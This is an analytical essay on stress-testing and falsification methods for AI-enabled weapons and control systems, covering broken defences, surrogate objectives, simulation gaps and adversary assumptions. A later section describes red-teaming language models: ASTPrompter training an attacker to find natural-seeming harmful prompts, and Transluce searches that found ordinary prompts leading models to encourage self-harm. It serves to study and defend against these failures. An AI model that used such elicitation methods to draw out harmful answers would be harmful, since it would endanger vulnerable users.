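Research on attacking image classifiers went through a long period in which failed attacks gave false reassurance. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven of them relied on spoiling the gradient, which shows what small change to the image would most reduce the margin. Some added a step that has no useful gradient, such as rounding pixel values, and others added randomness or made the gradient vanish. The attacks then failed, although images that the classifier would misclassify still existed. With better attacks, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

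They made two simple repairs. When a step had no gradient, they ran it normally but calculated the gradient as if a smooth step had replaced it. When the defence was random, they averaged the gradient over many draws.

Developers were slow to learn this lesson. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all 13 of the newer defences they examined, even though most of the developers had already tried attacks designed for their own defence. AutoAttack now exposes many of these weak defences, but testing a defence can still require an attack designed for it.

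A score-based search of a simulator can be misled in the same way, even though it uses no gradients. If the weapon's software rounds its camera image to 256 brightness levels, a tiny change in glare may leave every pixel, and therefore the margin, unchanged. Glare would then appear not to matter, although larger changes would alter the margin. The same false impression arises when softmax confidence levels off.

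Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs, which carry over well:

- random sampling finds failures that the guided search misses;
- a search that takes one step does better than one that takes many;
- a search without access to the internals does better than one with access;
- allowing larger disturbances does not produce more failures;
- even unlimited disturbances do not always produce a failure.

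The last of these is easy to try on a weapon. Testers can let the simulator replace the airliner's image with a bomber's, and if the search still reports no wrong label, the search is broken.

### Objectives that lead into a dead end

A search can also steadily improve its surrogate objective without getting closer to a failure. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved controllers for a simulated robot that had to cross a maze. The usual objective was how close the robot ended to the goal. In the harder of the two mazes, the direct route ran into dead ends, and a successful robot first had to travel away from the goal.

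Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal. It scores a controller by how far the robot's final position is from the nearest final positions of other robots, including a store of earlier ones, so it rewards ending up somewhere new. The results for the harder maze were:

| What the search rewarded | Runs that solved the maze |
|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 3 of 40 |
| Nothing (random selection) | 4 of 40 |
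| Novelty | 39 of 40 |

The sensible objective did no better than having none. A weapon test could have the same problem. Suppose a weapon labels an aircraft on first detection, keeps that label as the aircraft approaches, and fires within 8 kilometres. Haze makes it most likely to mislabel an airliner at 20 kilometres, so the failing run has to start far away and then close in. A search that scores each run by how far the airliner is from firing range will start the airliner nearer and nearer, and the score will improve from 12 kilometres to zero. By then the camera has a clear view from the start, and the label is always right.

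In a weapon test, a run could count as novel if it produced a sequence of labels and modes that no earlier run had produced. The search would then keep a run in which the tracker dropped the airliner and picked it up again under another identity, even if the margin stayed high. But novelty helps only when the number of different behaviours is manageable. When Lehman and Stanley opened the maze's outer wall, robots could score well on novelty by wandering into empty space, and novelty search lost most of its advantage.

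In a milder version of this trap, the search keeps finding the same easy failure. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a simulated car that must keep its heading within 90 degrees of the road's direction and stay within 2 metres of the centreline. Counting left and right separately, there are four requirements. (Combining degrees and metres in one score also raises the scale problem.) In 50 trials, a robustness-guided tool found violations of only the two heading requirements. The falling score and the list of failures alone would have made the search look successful, but they would not have shown whether the car could stray more than 2 metres from the centreline.

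The tool Synthify works on one requirement at a time. It usually picks the one with the lowest robustness so far, but with a set probability it picks one at random. Across eight control systems, it found violations of 137.7 per cent more of the separate requirements than the established tool did. Testing a weapon with separate rules for airliners, ambulances and friendly vehicles needs a similar method, or the search may use all its test runs on whichever class is easiest to mistake for a valid target.

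### When a tool finds failures and reports none

The Part-X results in the 2026 competition show how much finding failures can differ from estimating them. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) designed Part-X to determine what to conclude when the budget runs out without a failure, a question ordinary falsification leaves open. They hoped this would make search usable in certification.

Part-X starts by treating the whole input range as one box and running a few inputs spread across it. It fits a Gaussian process to their robustness and adds runs where the model predicts the lowest robustness. If the model's cautious lower limit is above zero throughout the box, Part-X marks the box as safe. If the upper limit is below zero throughout, it marks the box as failing. Otherwise it cuts the box in two and repeats this in each part. The reported failing share is the fraction of the input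 range where the fitted models predict a violation, not a count of failed runs.

Part-X did well on a simulated F-16 with a system that pulls the aircraft up before it hits the ground. The test varied three starting angles and required altitude to stay above zero for 15 seconds. From a starting altitude of 2,300 feet, Part-X estimated the failing share at 0.0687 per cent, close to the 0.0679 per cent from uniform random sampling. At 2,338.5 feet neither method found a failure, but Part-X still allowed for a failing share of about 3 in a million. Altitude varies smoothly with the starting angles, so the model could use runs that nearly hit the ground to predict which angles might lead to a crash.

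The competition's requirements are less kind. The table compares Part-X with uniform random search on six of them, all with constrained inputs. Dividing the failures that random search found by the number of runs it made gives a rough failing share:

| Requirement | Failing share from random search | Part-X: average runs to first failure | Part-X: 95% interval for the failing share |
|---|---|---|---|
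| AT52, staying in second gear | 1.35% | 66.5 | 0 to 0 |
| CCx, gaps between five cars | 0.07% | 607.1 | 0 to 0 |
| CC4, the last gap reopening in time | None found | None found | 0 to 0 |
| AT54, staying in fourth gear | 2.1% | 85.0 | 0 to 7.7% |
| AT51, staying in first gear | 4.9% | 13.3 | 22.2% to 58.6% |
| CC1, the last gap staying small | 6.1% | 17.6 | 28.3% to 88.6% |

AT52 is the strangest row. Random search needed 74.1 runs on average to find a failure, which suggests that about one input in 74 fails. With ten trials, a reasonable 95 per cent range for that share is 0.6 to 2.3 per cent, which excludes zero. Part-X also found a failure in all ten trials, yet its own interval for the failing share runs from zero to zero.

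Rounding can't be the reason, because the same results include limits as small as 0.0027 per cent, printed in scientific notation, and a share of 1.35 per cent is 500 times larger.

Smoothing is a better candidate, because Pedrielli and colleagues assume that robustness is smooth within each region, while AT52 depends only on which gear is engaged. Hoxha's *Benchmarks for Temporal Logic Requirements for Automotive Systems* describes a transmission model in which the gear changes once the speed has stayed past a threshold for a set time. Each gear change therefore depends on a graded quantity, but the formula for AT52 doesn't use it.

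Suppose a safe run scores 0.5 and a failed run −0.5. If one run in 74 fails, the average score is 0.487 and the standard deviation is 0.115, so zero lies 4.2 standard deviations below the average. A bell curve with that average and standard deviation would put only one input in 80,000 below zero, about a thousandth of the true share. Because failures are rare, the scores hardly vary, and the model's predictions have too little uncertainty. A failed run lowers the prediction only for very similar inputs. With about seven settings each for throttle and brake, those inputs make up a tiny part of the input range.

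Part-X is meant to avoid this by fitting a separate model to each box, but it was limited to 2,000 runs. Splitting the range of each of the 14 inputs once makes 16,384 boxes, so the boxes must have stayed large. This explanation fits the AT52 result, but nobody has tested it. It also doesn't fully account for CCx, whose robustness is an ordinary distance between cars. Failures in CCx may be too rare for a model to map from 2,000 runs.

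The interval for AT52 probably has zero width because of how Part-X reports uncertainty. For the F-16, the printed limits match the average estimate from 50 repeated searches plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of those estimates, with negative values set to zero, provided the column labelled as the standard error contains squared values. Such an interval measures how much the estimates vary between searches. If all ten searches for AT52 estimated zero, the interval would have zero width even if the assumption they shared was wrong. The zero width could also be a mistake in preparing the table. Rerunning AT52 with the public code and printing the estimate from each search could settle the question.

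Part-X also appears to overestimate the share of inputs that fail. On ten of the constrained requirements, including AT51 and CC1, its whole interval lies well above the share that random search implies. If at least 22 per cent of inputs broke AT51, as its interval implies, spread-out runs should have found a failure within about five attempts, but Part-X needed 13 on average. This may be because Part-X places extra runs near failures, which could lower the model's predictions over the rest of the box. For a weapon, overestimating is the safer mistake, but a tester can't know in advance whether the estimate for a given requirement will be too high or too low.

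CC4 is closer to what a weapon tester would face, because neither Part-X nor random search found any failure. Two other tools, CRLFal and ForeSee, each found one in eight of ten trials. Someone who saw only the Part-X result, with no failures found and an estimated failing share of zero, would have taken it as strong evidence that no failures existed. The true share may still be so small that zero is a fair approximation.

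Khandait and colleagues publish these intervals without analysing them in depth, as did Khandait (2025) in *ARCH-COMP 2025*, which gives the same interval for AT52. The Part-X team submitted no new results for 2026, so the match doesn't independently confirm the interval.

### Checking a surrogate before relying on it

Defenders of surrogates can fairly reply that these problems are detectable. The simplest check is to reserve some of the runs for uniform random sampling. Setting aside a tenth of Part-X's 2,000 runs would have given a 93 per cent chance of seeing at least one AT52 failure, enough to contradict an interval of zero to zero. The check is weak when failures are rarer, because 200 runs without a failure rule out only a failing share above about 1.5 per cent, and a weapon should be far below that. Testers can learn more from the random runs by making them on an older version of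 the software or in harsher conditions, where failures are common enough to count.

Another check is to plant failures where the surrogate indicates safety. For example, an engineer could add a fault to a copy of the weapon's software so that the weapon fires on any aircraft whose transponder code changes during a turn, whatever the classifier's margin. The search team then runs its usual test without knowing about the fault. If the search finds 14 of 20 planted faults, its true success rate on faults of that kind is probably between 46 and 88 per cent. Real faults may be harder to find than ones an engineer thought of, so this range is better treated as an upper estimate.

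Planting a failure also helps an engineer interpret a search that finds nothing. The competition includes five artificial models made to test falsification tools, and Khandait reports that in 2025 no tool could break the requirement for one of them, SB2. That result alone doesn't show whether the tools missed the failures or there were none within reach. An engineer who has planted a failure can replay it to confirm that it was there and the search missed it.

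Testers can also compare the surrogate with measured failure rates. They could sort several thousand runs into ten groups by margin and record the share of failures in each. The highest-margin group is the one to examine. If it contains even a few failures while the groups next to it contain none, the weapon has a fault that the margin doesn't track. A single correlation figure could miss this because it mostly reflects the low-margin groups, where failures are common. The F-16 comparison was a check of this general kind, and Part-X passed it. Extrapolating from the margin did badly on a similar check in Wu and Hilton's work on language models. Both teams could measure the true failure rates because their systems ran quickly, which isn't the case for a tester whose simulations take five minutes each.

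Rerunning every reported failure on the real system is worthwhile, but it catches only false alarms. Synthify replaces a neural-network controller with a simple formula that runs much faster. For the car in the lane example, the steering command is roughly 0.21 times the heading error, minus 0.31 times the distance from the centreline, minus 0.27. When the search finds a violation with the formula in control, Synthify tries the same input with the real controller, and if the violation disappears it adjusts the formula. This check can't reveal a failure that the real controller has and the formula lacks, because the search finds no violation at that input to rerun.

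Combining surrogates reduces the dependence on any one of them, but the results are uneven. On a pacemaker model with constrained inputs, ATheNA, which combines robustness with an engineer's score, found a failure in all ten trials, while random search did so in six. On CCx with free inputs, ATheNA succeeded in all ten trials and random search in seven. With constrained inputs, ATheNA succeeded in three and random search in six. The engineer's score was the same in both CCx experiments, so testers should repeat their checks whenever they change what the simulator may vary.

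Averaging can also let one surrogate cancel out another. Giving each surrogate its own share of the runs avoids this, and the number of extra runs is predictable. If one of three surrogates would lead to a failure in 300 runs and the other two never would, taking turns finds the failure in about 900. The surrogates also have to fail for different reasons. Three margins taken from the same classifier would all miss a fault in the launcher. A margin, a record of how long labels persist and a count of mode changes would instead each draw on a different part of the weapon.

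## Whether the failures found are the ones that would occur

A search might find that a weapon fires on an airliner when the sun jumps 20 degrees across the sky between two camera frames. Some testers would treat this as a defect to repair, because the same fault may also cause failures in conditions that do occur. Others would set it aside, because engineers have limited time for repairs and a long list of impossible failures gives the people who decide whether to field the weapon a distorted picture of the risk.

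Calling a failure "unrealistic" can mean that its conditions are physically impossible, that they are unlikely in use, or that the failure doesn't recur outside the simulator. The answers can differ, as four invented failures show. In each one, the weapon fires on an airliner:

| Conditions | Physically possible? | Likely in use? | Recurs outside the simulator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sun jumps between frames | No | No | Nobody can test it |
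| Volcanic ash, a low sun and a faulty transponder coincide | Yes | No | Yes |
| There is light haze, and the simulator draws the airliner's tail wrongly | Yes | Yes | No |
| The airliner turns in front of a low sun | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The failure caused by the jumping sun may still lead an engineer to code that also mishandles a passing cloud, so there is some reason to repair every failure found. But the badly drawn tail should be fixed in the simulator, because changing the weapon to suit it could make the weapon worse.

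### Images that no longer show the right object

Some of the best evidence about invalid cases comes from programs that generate test images for classifiers. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) compared five such generators on handwritten digits, photographs of house numbers and ImageNet pictures. They counted an image as valid if a person could confidently give it one of the task's labels. They recruited 220 people online, had each image judged by two of them, and left out of the results any image on which the two disagreed.

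A valid image can still be a bad test. The generators start from an image whose label they know and assume that their changes preserve it. If a 5 has turned into a 1, a classifier that answers "1" is right, but the test reports a failure. For house numbers, where every test was meant to show a 5, the results were:

| Generator | What it changes | Valid images | Valid images that still showed a 5 |
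|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | Settings inside an image-generating network | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | Settings inside an image-generating network | 81% | 46% |
| DeepJanus | The outline of the digit | 61% | 9% |

On average, only 38 per cent of the valid images kept their label. Sinvad's images looked like real house numbers, but more than nine out of ten no longer showed a 5, so the classifier was right not to answer "5". On the other sets, between 54 and 100 per cent of valid images kept their labels. Each set tested only one class, so other classes might give different figures.

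A weapon test that used such a generator could turn an airliner into a bomber and then count the classifier's correct answer, "bomber", as an error. A simulator avoids this by placing a known object in the scene, but it can still add so much haze that nobody could identify the object. Riccio and Tonella would call that image invalid, but a weapon that fires on something unidentifiable has still failed. Weapon testers therefore need a different standard, based on whether the sensor could physically receive the image. They can enforce much of it by limiting how fast the light changes, how sharply an airliner turns and how much the noise differs from one frame to the next.

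Automatic filters are a poor substitute for these limits. The two filters in the study learned to reconstruct the classifier's training images and rejected any test image that they reconstructed badly. Their verdicts matched people's 78 per cent of the time, and the errors included both rejecting valid images and accepting invalid ones. One filter rejected all of DeepJanus's house-number images and the other accepted 1 per cent, although people found 61 per cent valid. Both accepted all of Sinvad's ImageNet pictures, although people found only 60 per cent valid. A filter of this kind would probably discard an unfamiliar type of airliner, which is one of the most important cases to include in a weapon test.

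### From the simulator to the test track

Experiments can test whether a failure recurs. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) simulated an automated car turning right while a pedestrian crossed the road, hesitated and walked on. The simulator contained a detailed copy of a real test site in California. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted. They counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. About 2 per cent of the 1,294 simulated runs were unsafe.

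They then ran seven of these cases at the real site, with a dummy as the pedestrian:

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5, including a collision |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with only safe cases nearby | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Simulation was clearly useful for choosing track tests, since 5 of 8 track runs were unsafe for cases that were unsafe in simulation, compared with 1 of 15 for cases that were safe in simulation. There were too few runs to show how far a safe simulation result can be trusted. Even if the 15 runs were independent, the true share of unsafe runs could be anywhere from 0.2 to 32 per cent. The one unsafe run among those 15 was also a very near miss, with a smallest distance of 1.94 metres, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

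The same case could fail for different reasons. In one run, the car's software failed to detect the dummy for at least a second, and the car hit it. In another run of that case, the software detected the dummy but kept switching between yielding and overtaking. An unsafe track run therefore doesn't prove that the simulator predicted the cause correctly. Fremont and colleagues repeated identical simulations and got different paths each time. They suggest that cases that vary little between simulations may be the easiest to reproduce on a track.

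Newer studies show the simulator misleading testers in both directions. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, built a small car and a simulated copy of it. They tested two kinds of driving software. The "end-to-end" software was a neural network that turned camera images directly into driving commands, while the "modular" software located obstacles with a depth sensor and then planned a path. Besides pure simulation, they tried a real car that received simulated sensor data, and a real car whose live sensor data had simulated objects added to it, which they call mixed reality. No method produced a failure on the easier tests. On the others, the number of failed runs was:

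| Test | Real car | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, hard obstacle course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard obstacle course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

Someone who relied on the simulation would have fixed a fault that the real car didn't have and missed two of its actual faults. The team traced the modular software's error to perception. When they gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, every run succeeded, in simulation and on the real car.

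This is a problem for simulated tests of a weapon's classifier, which depend on how things look to a sensor. Mixed reality is a promising but partial alternative. Testers could mount the weapon's sensor on an ordinary aircraft, insert a simulated airliner into the live images, and record whether the weapon would have fired. The background, vibration and sensor noise would then be real, but the airliner's appearance, which the classifier has to interpret correctly, would still be simulated.

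Faults in the rules around a classifier may carry over from simulation to the real system more reliably, although the evidence is thin. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) describes SaFUZZ, a tool that looks for faults in how small drones switch between flight modes. Field tests reproduced four of six faults found in the simulator. The other two concerned the failsafe and the geofence, a virtual boundary that the drone should not cross. The simulator differed from the real drone in both of these functions, which have equivalents in a weapon.

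Research on the gap between simulation and reality hasn't yet established which differences change a test from "pass" to "fail". Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies, of which 76 per cent tried to reduce the gap. Only 61 reported measurements of more than one type, such as sensor accuracy together with driving behaviour, and even those measurements don't show which differences change the verdict. A buyer should therefore ask a simulator's supplier how often simulated and real tests reached the same verdict, since realistic images don't guarantee matching verdicts. The comparison has to include cases that were safe in simulation as well as the failures.

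### Why the most likely failure can mislead

Adaptive stress testing looks for the single most likely failure, which may not be of the most probable kind. Likelihood here means probability density, the probability per unit of volume in the space of conditions. The chance of a kind of failure is its average density multiplied by its volume, so a kind with a lower density can be more probable if it occupies more volume.

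Suppose a weapon fires on an airliner in two separate regions of conditions. Region A covers a narrow range of heights, headings and sun angles, and region B covers a broad range of all three. The probability density is ten times as high in A as in B, but A is only a tenth as wide in each of the three conditions. Its volume is therefore a thousandth of B's, and its total probability is a hundredth of B's. A search for the most likely failure returns a point in A. If the engineers repair only A, they remove about 1 per cent of the failures.

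Which failure is "most likely" can also depend on how testers describe the conditions, because probability density is measured per unit. A search over visibility in kilometres may pick a different failure from a search over the logarithm of visibility, even for the same weapon in the same weather. The total probability of a region of conditions is the same on either scale.

Another problem is that when a run contains many small disturbances, the most likely failure doesn't look like any that engineers would see in service. If a run has 1,200 independent sensor errors, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, the most likely list of errors is 1,200 zeros. But in an actual run the squares of the errors add up to about 1,200, and almost always to between 1,050 and 1,350, so a run with no errors essentially never happens. Similarly, the most likely failure has errors only where they help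 to cause it and near-perfect sensors the rest of the time, though it may still show engineers what matters.

### Sampling the whole range of failures

The alternative is to draw failures in proportion to how often they would occur. Plain sampling does this but needs far too many runs. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, train a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators, which turns random noise into a sample by removing the noise in small steps. Here the sample is a sequence of disturbances, and the training has four steps:

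1. Draw sequences from the operational distribution, simulate them, and record the robustness of each run.
2. Set a threshold that the worst 30 or 50 per cent of the runs fall below.
3. Train the model on the runs below the threshold, so that it can produce a sequence for any robustness a tester requests.
4. Request sequences with robustness between the threshold and failure, simulate them, lower the threshold, and repeat until it reaches failure.

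They compared the results with 1,000 real failures from plain sampling. Coverage is the share of those real failures that had at least one generated sample close by. Two of their problems were a simulated lunar lander that had to touch down on a pad and an F-16 with an automatic system for avoiding the ground:

| Problem and method | Share of generated runs that failed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Lander, diffusion | 67% | 88% |
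| Lander, adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% |
| Lander, cross-entropy | 0% | None |
| F-16, diffusion | 69% | 98% |
| F-16, adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.2% |
| F-16, cross-entropy | 42% | 34% |

On the lander, adaptive stress testing had the highest failure rate but found almost none of the variety among failures. Anyone comparing the methods by number of failures would have chosen it. The F-16 result is more surprising because Delecki and colleagues found no sign of separate kinds of failure there. Adaptive stress testing presumably produced near-copies of one failure, while real failures were scattered widely around it. The arithmetic above would lead us to expect this, since each F-16 run has 1,200 sensor errors.

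Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, extended the method to a car at a crossroads, where the model also takes the starting positions and speeds into account. They trained one model for each direction from which the other car could arrive:

| Other car comes from | Failure rate, plain sampling | Failure rate, diffusion | Coverage, diffusion | Coverage, cross-entropy |
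|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.000145% | 21.3% | 80% | No failures found |
| West | 0.00217% | 0.94% | 43% | 24% |
| East | 0.00925% | 1.6% | 78% | 38% |
| North | 0.0757% | 0.48% | 90% | 48% |

The diffusion model's gain over plain sampling was very large for the rarest failures but modest for the most common, where its failure rate was only about six times as high. The cross-entropy method produced too many rare kinds of failure from the east and missed some of the common ones from the west. The diffusion model also missed more than half of the failures from the west.

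Both diffusion methods rank runs by a graded distance, such as the gap between two cars, so they have the same trouble with yes-or-no outcomes as the cross-entropy method. The training also leaves out importance sampling weights, so errors in one round can carry over into the next.

Few weapon testers could check the result this way, since plain sampling needed 2 billion runs to collect 1,000 lander failures. The "real" failures are also only those that would occur under the assumed disturbances. Wang and colleagues chose their level of sensor noise to make failures common enough to count.

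### Rewarding realism in language-model tests

People who test language models face a similar choice. A search for prompts that produce harmful answers often turns up text that no user would type. *ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea behind adaptive stress testing by training an attacking model to find prompts that are both successful and likely. It measures likelihood by perplexity, which is low when a language model assigns the text a high probability. On a Llama model, the attack's success rate was 5.1 times higher, and its prompts were 2.1 times more likely as measured with the model under attack. The attack also worked on three other models. A single setting controls the balance between success and likelihood, so testers can see how much the success rate falls as prompts become more natural.

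This shows that making tests more realistic doesn't always reduce the number of failures found, but a language model can assign high probability to a text that users rarely send. Similarly, a network trained on aerial photographs might rate a scene as natural, but that rating wouldn't show how often a weapon would encounter the scene.

Transluce, a non-profit AI research laboratory, uses reinforcement learning to write realistic prompts that bring out a specified behaviour. Its propensity bound is a lower limit on how often, and how strongly, a model's answers fit a written description of that behaviour. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a page about partner organisations, the bound guides the search, and some of the prompts it found looked ordinary but led models to encourage self-harm. A lower limit suits rare failures because it can rise while the behaviour is still too rare to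 appear in a handful of answers. A low value isn't evidence of safety, because the behaviour could be more common or stronger than the bound indicates.

Transluce's later catalogue, *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), contains over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six models. In one, a model replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. The team estimated how often each behaviour occurs by collecting many answers to the same kind of prompt, and found rates from 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Each rate applies only to that kind of prompt, so the risk in use also depends on how often people send such prompts, just as a weapon's risk depends on how often it meets the conditions in which it fails.

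The search also found cases that met a loose definition of failure but were not real failures. An early automated judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouragement to self-harm, and Chowdhury and colleagues had to revise its rules repeatedly, checking them against human judgements. A weapon simulator could have the same weakness if, for example, its rule for a wrong engagement counted a radar lock as a shot.

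Another approach is to search for categories of prompt instead of single prompts. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) look for categories general enough to turn up in real use but specific enough to cause failures. For a weapon, a category might be "an airliner turning in front of a low sun". Because a category covers a range of situations instead of one exact case, testers can use flight records and weather data to estimate how often it occurs.

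*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents RareTrap, a method that estimates how often a model would give severe answers if its prompts followed an explicitly stated distribution. The estimates agreed closely with plain sampling wherever the researchers ran both, but the researchers make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events. Readers can judge whether the stated distribution fits the use they have in mind. If it doesn't, an estimate that is accurate for that distribution may still be wrong for their use.

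### When an enemy chooses the conditions

An enemy may deliberately change the conditions a weapon faces, so that the operational distribution assumed in testing no longer holds. Testers can estimate the chance of haze from past weather and the paths of airliners from past flights. They can't estimate the chance of a new decoy this way, because an enemy will use it more often once it works. Past data may even be misleading, since a countermeasure that nobody has used yet has a frequency of zero.

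Adaptive stress testing uses a reward that favours likely disturbances. This makes sense for sensor noise, but strong jamming would count as improbable, so the reward would steer the search away from it even though such jamming is the enemy's best option.

The usual reply is to treat nature as random and the enemy's choices as worst case. Testers list the actions open to the enemy, estimate the failure probability for each with nature drawn at random, and report the highest:

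worst-case probability = the maximum, over every permitted action a, of P(wrong engagement | a).

In adaptive stress testing, the equivalent is to penalize the search when it uses unlikely weather or sensor noise, but not when it uses permitted enemy actions. An airliner's crew isn't trying to make the weapon fail, so its actions would be treated as random and unlikely ones would be penalized.

This makes the estimate independent of how often the enemy acts, but it still depends on what the enemy can do. In the toy example, the weapon fires on the airliner when the disturbance exceeds 4. Suppose the enemy can add a fixed amount to the natural disturbance, for instance by spoofing a signal:

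| Most the enemy can add | Chance of a wrong engagement | Compared with no enemy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0032% | 1 |
| 1 | 0.13% | 43 times |
| 2 | 2.3% | 720 times |
| 3 | 16% | 5,000 times |

Raising the assumed limit from 1 to 3 increases the estimate more than a hundredfold. Careful sampling can reduce the statistical error to 10 per cent, so this assumption about the enemy may matter far more than the choice of estimator.

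Testers must also decide what to assume the enemy knows. Suppose a decoy causes a wrong engagement in 2 per cent of encounters in clear air and none in haze, jamming causes one in 2 per cent of encounters in haze and none in clear air, and each kind of weather occurs half the time. An enemy who must choose between the two without knowing the weather causes a wrong engagement in 1 per cent of encounters, and the rate rises to 2 per cent if the enemy can check the weather first.

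Under the US Department of Defense directive, testing should help ensure that weapons work as anticipated in realistic environments against adaptive adversaries who take realistic and practicable countermeasures. "Adaptive" suggests an enemy who reacts to conditions and learns from results. "Realistic and practicable" rules out an enemy with unlimited powers, but the directive doesn't specify how strong a jammer or how convincing a decoy testers should assume.

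Physical limits rule out some of the failures a search finds. A jammer of known power has a limited effect at a given distance, and a decoy has to fit on whatever carries it. Riccio and Tonella regard pixel-level changes as better suited to security testing than to ordinary testing, because such patterns rarely arise by accident. An enemy might paint a pattern on an aircraft, but could not change individual pixels in the weapon's camera image without access to the weapon's electronics.

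Testers can then report the failure probability for several levels of enemy capability, as the table above does, instead of a single figure that leaves the assumed capability unstated. If each estimate takes 450 runs, testing 20 countermeasures takes 9,000, and testing combinations takes many more. The highest of 20 noisy estimates also tends to be too high, so testers should measure the worst countermeasure again with fresh runs. Even then, the worst case may not predict what happens in combat, because the enemy may lack the equipment or prefer to use it elsewhere. The reported risk also excludes any tactic that nobody thought to list.
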